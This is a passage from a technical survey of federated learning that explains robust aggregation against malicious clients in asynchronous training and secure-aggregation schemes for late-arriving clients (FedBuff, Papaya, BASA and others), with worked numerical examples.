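Otsuka and colleagues trained on MNIST with $p = 0.5$ and on CIFAR-10 with $p = 0.1$. Methods that took a robust average of only the participating clients collapsed by the fourth epoch on MNIST and in the first on CIFAR-10. Training continued with DeMoA, which had the highest final accuracy in most settings. DeMoA did poorly with some of the other averaging rules, which the researchers attribute to low participation together with too many malicious clients for those rules.

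Otsuka and colleagues prove that low participation slows training but does not raise the long-run error that malicious clients can cause. But the condition on the number of malicious clients can be strict. In a simplified example from the paper, the guarantee at $p = 0.1$ holds only up to about 0.2% malicious clients, a hundredth of the share in the experiments. They leave attacks designed to exploit the remembered momentum to future work.

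The rule assumes that all clients take part equally often. If a slow client takes part with probability $q$ instead of $p$, its momentum shrinks just as fast between reports but receives fewer new gradients. On average it settles at $q/p$ times the client's true gradient, so a client that takes part a fifth as often as expected has momentum a fifth of the proper size. Using each client's own probability in the formula would remove this bias, but the server would have to know or estimate those probabilities.

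### Counting updates instead of clients

Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, argue that in asynchronous training the share of malicious updates matters more than the share of malicious clients. Their server keeps each client's latest momentum and weights it by the number of updates that client has sent. It then takes a weighted median, the value at which the running total of the weights passes half their sum.

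Suppose two clients have sent 100 updates each and three have sent 20 each. Which measure is safer depends on who the attackers are:

| Malicious clients | Share of clients | Share of updates | Median with equal votes | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three slow ones | 60% | 23% | Fails | Holds |
| The two fast ones | 40% | 77% | Holds | Fails |

In the PoiSAFL experiments, for example, malicious clients would send about 38% of the updates although they are 20% of the clients. This would still meet Dahan and Levy's condition that less than half of the updates are malicious at any time, but by a much smaller margin than if each client counted equally.

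Each client also corrects its own history, which is more accurate than an estimate by the server. It evaluates its new batch on both the current model and the previous one it received. The difference shows how the gradient has changed, and the client adjusts its old average accordingly:

$$d_s = g(w_s) + \Big(1 - \frac1s\Big)\big(d_{s-1} - g(w_{s-1})\big)$$

Here $s$ counts the client's updates, $w_s$ is the model for update $s$, and both gradients use the new batch. In the example with loss $w^2/2$, suppose each batch adds a random error to the gradient. After two updates, $d_2$ equals the gradient at the current weight plus the average of the two errors. The old batch therefore still helps reduce noise, even though the old model no longer affects the result. The method requires a second gradient computation per update.

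For convex losses, Dahan and Levy prove that the error remaining after $T$ updates shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, even with malicious clients. They note that earlier guarantees for asynchronous training left an error that did not vanish. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, weighted rules consistently gave higher accuracy than unweighted ones. In one test, eight of the 17 clients were malicious and sent 30% or 40% of the updates.

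The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Weighting clients by their number of updates is then sensible, because a client that has sent more updates has a less noisy average. With non-IID data, the same weights pull the model towards fast clients, which is the opposite of what Fraboni and colleagues' correction does.

### Clients that rarely report

All these methods know least about the clients they hear from least often. Dahan and Levy's analysis quantifies one part of the problem. It limits the average squared error of a client's momentum to

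$$\frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the number of updates the client has sent and $\tilde\sigma^2$ depends on batch noise and on how irregular the clients' delays are. The limit for a client with four updates is 100 times as high as for one with 400. A client that is slow but regular does not raise $\tilde\sigma^2$, whereas one whose delays vary a lot does.

Age causes a different error in SecureAFL. The further the model has moved since a client last reported, the more a mistake in $H$ matters. Gao and colleagues measured the estimation error relative to the true update on FashionMNIST. It averaged 0.81 in rounds 200 to 300 and fell to 0.59 after round 700. Always guessing zero would give an error of 1, so the estimates improve on that but are far from accurate. Their convergence bound includes this error as a term that does not shrink with longer training.

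SecureAFL's method of inferring curvature may be part of the cause. As the paper defines it, the server uses the differences between a client's last real update and the server's own estimates from the previous three rounds. With 50 clients drawn at random, there is a 94% chance that a given client has sent nothing in those rounds, so the server often extrapolates from its own earlier estimates.

An honest client can also fail the filter because its data have changed. If a phone's owner starts writing in another language, the new data alone might change the phone's gradient by 1 while the model weight moves by only 0.2, which gives a ratio of about 5 when 1 is normal. A slow client collects more new data between reports, so its jumps may be larger. These jumps matter most late in training, when the model hardly moves. SecureAFL compares each update with the last one the client sent, whether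 or not the server accepted it, so a lasting change should normally lead to only one rejected update. A client that reports every 500 rounds must then wait another 500 rounds before it can contribute.

None of the experiments measures how much this harms slow clients. In SecureAFL's FashionMNIST tests, each of the 50 clients sent about 400 updates over 20,000 rounds, so every client had a long history. Gao and colleagues also raised the maximum delay from 5 to 50 rounds and found that the error stayed stable, but this changed only how old a client's starting model was, not how often the client reported.

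SecureAFL's error also stayed stable when the data was much more uneven, up to a setting in which clients in one tenth of the groups held 90% of the examples of each class. This suggests that the median does not simply discard information from a minority of clients. However, those clients sent updates as often as the others. A test in which the only clients with a certain class also send updates a tenth as often would show whether the server can still learn that class from its estimates.

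## Keeping single updates private when clients arrive at different times

The defences in the last two sections let the server read individual updates, which secure aggregation hides to protect clients' data. In secure aggregation, clients add random numbers, called masks, to their updates, and the masks cancel when the server sums the updates. This works only if the right clients report with the right masks, which is hard to arrange when some clients are late.

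### How masks cancel

Suppose three clients want to send 3, 5 and 4 for one model weight. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 104 becomes 4 and −20 becomes 80. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its number and the other subtracts from its own.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | + 70 + 20 | 93 |
| 2 | 5 | − 70 + 45 | 80 |
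| 3 | 4 | − 20 − 45 | 39 |

The numbers sent add up to 212, which wraps around to 12, the sum of the three updates. The server learns nothing about an update from any single number sent, because a random mask makes every value from 0 to 99 equally likely. In practice, each pair of clients shares a short random seed and expands it into a mask as long as the model.

If client 3 does not report, the server gets 73 instead of 8, because the masks 20 and 45 have not cancelled. The other clients can help the server reconstruct and remove them. But if client 3 was only slow and its masked update, 39, arrives after that, the server can add back 20 and 45 and read the original update, 4.

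SecAgg, the standard protocol, gives each client a private mask in addition to the pairwise masks it shares with other clients. The server recovers the private masks of clients that reported and the pairwise masks of those that did not. A late update therefore stays secret, but the server cannot use it. According to *CLIP* (2025), later protocols made secure aggregation more efficient but did not solve the straggler problem. *CLIP* instead shrinks the model on slow clients so that they finish sooner.

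### Why late arrival breaks the scheme

Clients choose new masks in every round, and *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Güler et al., 2021) points out that masks from different rounds therefore do not cancel. Suppose client 3 started in an earlier round, when it shared the masks 10 and 30 with the others. It sends 64 instead of 39, and the total is 37 instead of 12.

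Clients cannot agree in advance on which round's masks to use, because nobody knows how late each client will be. Permanent masks would cancel, but subtracting one of a client's messages from another would then reveal the difference between its two updates.

A server that applies each update on arrival has a more basic problem, since the sum of one update is the update itself. Hiding the update and publishing only the new global model would not help. With FedAsync's rule and $\alpha = 0.1$, anyone who has two successive versions can calculate the client's model:

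$$w^i = 10\,w_{t+1} - 9\,w_t$$

Clients could add enough random noise to conceal their own updates, but this makes the global model less accurate.

### The buffer as a group

FedBuff changes the model only after $K$ updates have arrived, and it needs only their sum. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* presents this as a way to combine asynchronous training with secure aggregation.

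Privacy favours a larger buffer than speed does. A buffer of $K = 10$ updates worked best in the paper's speed tests, but it hides each update among only nine others. If the nine other clients collude with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the total and expose the tenth.

The sum of the updates can also reveal something about a client, so FedBuff can add differential privacy, which limits how much the published model can depend on any one client's data. The server clips each update to a maximum size and adds noise to the sum, which takes less noise than hiding every update separately. Some methods also gain privacy from selecting clients at random. An asynchronous server cannot control which clients report, so FedBuff uses a method that does not need random selection. With weak privacy settings, FedBuff could outperform synchronous training, and with stricter ones it was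 about as accurate.

### Trusted hardware in Papaya

Something must still stop the server from reading the buffer's contents. Meta's Papaya uses an enclave, a protected part of an Intel processor whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Moving whole updates into the enclave is slow. For a 20 MB model, Huba and colleagues estimate 650 milliseconds for 100 updates and 6,500 for 1,000. Papaya sends the enclave only the seeds of the masks:

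1. The client checks a signed statement from the hardware about which program the enclave is running, and sets up an encrypted channel to it.
2. The client sends its masked update to the server and the 16-byte seed of the mask to the enclave.
3. The server adds up the masked updates as they arrive, while the enclave regenerates the masks and adds those up.
4. Once enough clients have contributed, the enclave releases the sum of the masks and ignores all further messages.
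5. The server subtracts this sum and gets the sum of the updates.

Clients don't need to be online at the same time or know about each other. For 1,000 updates, the data entering the enclave falls from 20 GB to about 16 KB, and the enclave outputs a single 20 MB mask. It still has to compute 1,000 masks.

The security proof covers even a malicious server, but it assumes that nobody can read the enclave's memory, change its program or forge its statement. Dishonest clients count toward the minimum number of clients, so if the minimum is 100 and the server controls 99 of those clients, it can compute the remaining client's update.

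So and colleagues object that an enclave's limited memory keeps the buffer small. This applies to an enclave that stores whole updates, but Papaya's enclave stores only a running sum of masks.

### Masks that survive different starting times

The scheme by So and colleagues avoids special hardware by having clients store pieces of each other's masks. Suppose a client's mask is 7. It picks a random slope, say 2, and gives client 1 the value $7 + 2 \times 1 = 9$ and client 2 the value $7 + 2 \times 2 = 11$. One value alone reveals nothing, because the slope is secret and the arithmetic wraps around. Some rounds later, another client, whose mask is 5, picks the slope 4 and gives clients 1 and 2 the values 9 and 13.

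When both updates are in the buffer, clients 1 and 2 each add the two pieces they hold and send the server 18 and 24. The straight line through these values starts at 12, which is the sum of the masks, $7 + 5$. The server can remove this sum without learning either mask, even though the clients chose their masks in different rounds.

The server learns the staleness-weighted sum of the updates in the buffer, which clients sent them, and how old each client's starting model was. In tests with 100 clients and $K = 10$, the method was almost as accurate as FedBuff, although it has to round updates to whole numbers.

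The main drawback of this method is the amount of communication, because every client must send a piece of each new mask to every other client. Suppose there are 100 clients, any 80 can restore the sum, and updates must stay private even if 50 clients collude. Each piece is then a thirtieth of the mask's size, so the 99 pieces a client sends for each mask add up to 3.3 times the size of an update. At least 80 clients must also respond when the buffer is full, which brings back some of the waiting.

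Wang, Yang and Li (2024), in *Buffered Asynchronous Secure Aggregation for Cross-Device Federated Learning*, attach masks to places in the buffer instead. In the three-client example, client 1 arrives first and adds masks of 70 and 20 to its update. It leaves the masks' seeds on the server, encrypted so that only the clients in second and third place can read them. Client 2 subtracts 70, adds a new mask of 45 and leaves the seed for that mask for the client in third place. Client 3 subtracts 20 and 45. The masks cancel regardless of which client takes each place or when it started training.

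This method, BASA, needs a server that follows the protocol and a trusted authority to issue the key for each place. The table shows how many seconds it took to reach 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 32 clients training at once.

| Average delay added | FedBuff, unprotected | BASA | Masks of So and colleagues | Synchronous SecAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 107 | 327 | 159 |
| 3 | 251 | 257 | 1,167 | 737 |
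| 6 | 478 | 479 | 2,281 | 1,248 |

BASA lets only one client upload at a time, so clients that arrive together have to queue. When clients are slow at random, they rarely arrive together, and BASA's extra time almost disappears. On a handwriting task without delays, BASA took 249 seconds and unprotected FedBuff took 55. No clients dropped out in these tests.

*DisAgg* (2026) describes another design, OPA, in which each client also sends its update in a single message. A random committee of clients holds the keys to the masks, and the server can compute the sum as soon as enough clients and committee members have reported.

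### Synchronous rounds on an asynchronous network

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*, Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026) return to synchronous rounds. "Asynchronous" in the title describes the network, where messages always arrive but may take arbitrarily long. The researchers avoid asynchronous training because stale updates can lower accuracy and fast clients would dominate the model. Fast clients would also lose more privacy, since each contribution reveals a little more about their data.

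Several aggregators replace the single server. With $n_a$ aggregators, of which $t_a$ are malicious, and $n_c$ clients, of which $t_c$ may stop responding for good, the protocol requires

$$n_a > 3t_a, \qquad n_c > 4t_c$$

The protocol still works if one of four aggregators sends false messages or stops working, and if up to 249 of 1,000 clients crash. Clients may try to learn each other's updates from the messages they receive, but they must follow the protocol.

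Each round has five steps:

1. A public shuffling rule divides the clients into equal clusters, each with one aggregator as its coordinator.
2. Each client trains, clips its update $g$ and sends its coordinator $h = g + As + e$. Here $A$ is a public matrix, $s$ a short secret and $e$ random noise. The client also splits $s$ into encrypted pieces, one for each aggregator.
3. The coordinator waits until at least $n_c - t_c$ clients across all clusters have reported. From its own cluster it picks the $\rho$ clients that it has included least often.
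4. The aggregators add up their pieces of these clients' secrets. With $n_a - t_a$ of the resulting sums, the coordinator can remove the combined mask, leaving the sum of the updates plus noise.
5. The aggregators exchange and average the cluster results, and sign each new model to certify that it follows from them.

Subtracting one group's sum from that of an overlapping group can reveal a single client's update, so the clusters never overlap and a coordinator can unmask only one sum per round. With four aggregators, each unmasking needs three of them. Any two sets of three share at least two aggregators, at least one of which is honest and will not help the coordinator unmask a second sum in that round.

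Del Pozzo and colleagues tested the inclusion rule in step 3 with 1,500 clients, one aggregator and no privacy noise. When the slow half of the clients held five of the ten classes, accuracy without the rule was about 50% on MNIST and 45% on CIFAR-5m, a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10. The rule raised accuracy to 98% and about 72%. When the slow clients held 90% of the data, the rule cut the rounds needed to reach 95% accuracy on MNIST from 158 to 24, but it slightly slowed training when they held only 10%. These comparisons are in rounds, so they leave out the extra time spent waiting for slow clients.

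The fairness result covers only the $n_c - 2t_c$ fastest clients, which is 502 out of 1,000 if the system must tolerate 249 crashes. The formal problem statement also assumes that any group of this size leads to the same best model, which rules out important data held only by the slowest clients. The test with five missing classes was more favourable because the slow clients' delays varied at random, so different ones could arrive in time. A client that is always among the last quarter to arrive might never contribute.

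Limiting how often clients contribute also reduces the noise each client needs. Over 300 rounds with 1,500 clients, 374 possible crashes, $\rho = 128$ and one aggregator, each client can contribute at most about 35 times under the paper's formula. Without the limit, a fast client could contribute 300 times and would need about three times as much noise. But the limit grows with the number of aggregators. With seven, enough to tolerate two malicious ones, it is 246, which removes most of the reduction in noise.

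The cryptography adds fairly little work for clients. The secret $s$ had 410 to 710 numbers in the timing tests, compared with 25,000 in a typical update, and a client's work does not grow with the number of clients. However, a client may have to download the model from $t_a + 1$ aggregators, and the largest model tested had only 550,000 parameters.

### The conflict with poisoning defences

The certificate proves that the aggregators added the updates correctly, but not that the clients sent honest updates. If client 3 in the first example sends 60 instead of 4, the server receives a sum of 68 instead of 12 and cannot identify which client caused the change. It also cannot take a median, test an update's direction or compare it with the client's earlier ones, as the SecureAFL defence of Gao and colleagues does.

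One compromise is to reveal the sums of small groups and take their median, much as BASGD does with its buffers. Larger groups protect privacy better but make the median less robust, because more of them contain a malicious client. If 1% of clients are malicious, a group of ten has a 10% chance of containing at least one, while a group of 128 has a 72% chance.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) mentions two other approaches, PEAR and FedGT. PEAR measures the similarity of encrypted updates, while FedGT uses group testing, which checks groups of clients instead of individuals to find malicious ones. If the groups overlap, their sums reveal more about each client. Del Pozzo and colleagues' separate clusters prevent this.

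Clients can also prove that a hidden update meets a condition. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proofs in RoFL and ELSA can only limit an update's size, while EIFFeL allows more checks but relies on public data to set them. SLVR splits updates and private test data among several computers, which jointly calculate how well one client's model performs on other clients' data. No computer sees the data or the updates, as long as fewer than half of the computers are malicious. Under attacks designed against each defence, SLVR outperformed earlier methods by up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

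*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) evaluates only the combined model. Clients report its loss on their own data, and the server adjusts the reputations of the clients that contributed to it. This works with secure aggregation, but honest clients may also lose reputation after a bad round, and malicious ones can report false losses.

SLVR and *Fast, Private, and Protected* both work in synchronous rounds. SLVR's accuracy test would probably penalise late updates from honest stragglers, as Sageflow's loss check can, because those updates started from an older version of the global model. A limit on update size is easier to apply to late updates, but PoiSAFL defeated one such limit, norm clipping, on non-IID FashionMNIST.

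Trusted hardware can keep updates private and still inspect them, without synchronous rounds. In FedBuff's original design, the enclave receives whole updates and clips each one before adding it to the sum. The clipping is meant for differential privacy, but it also limits what a malicious client can do, and the enclave could run other checks too. In Papaya's faster version, the enclave can't inspect updates because it receives only seeds.
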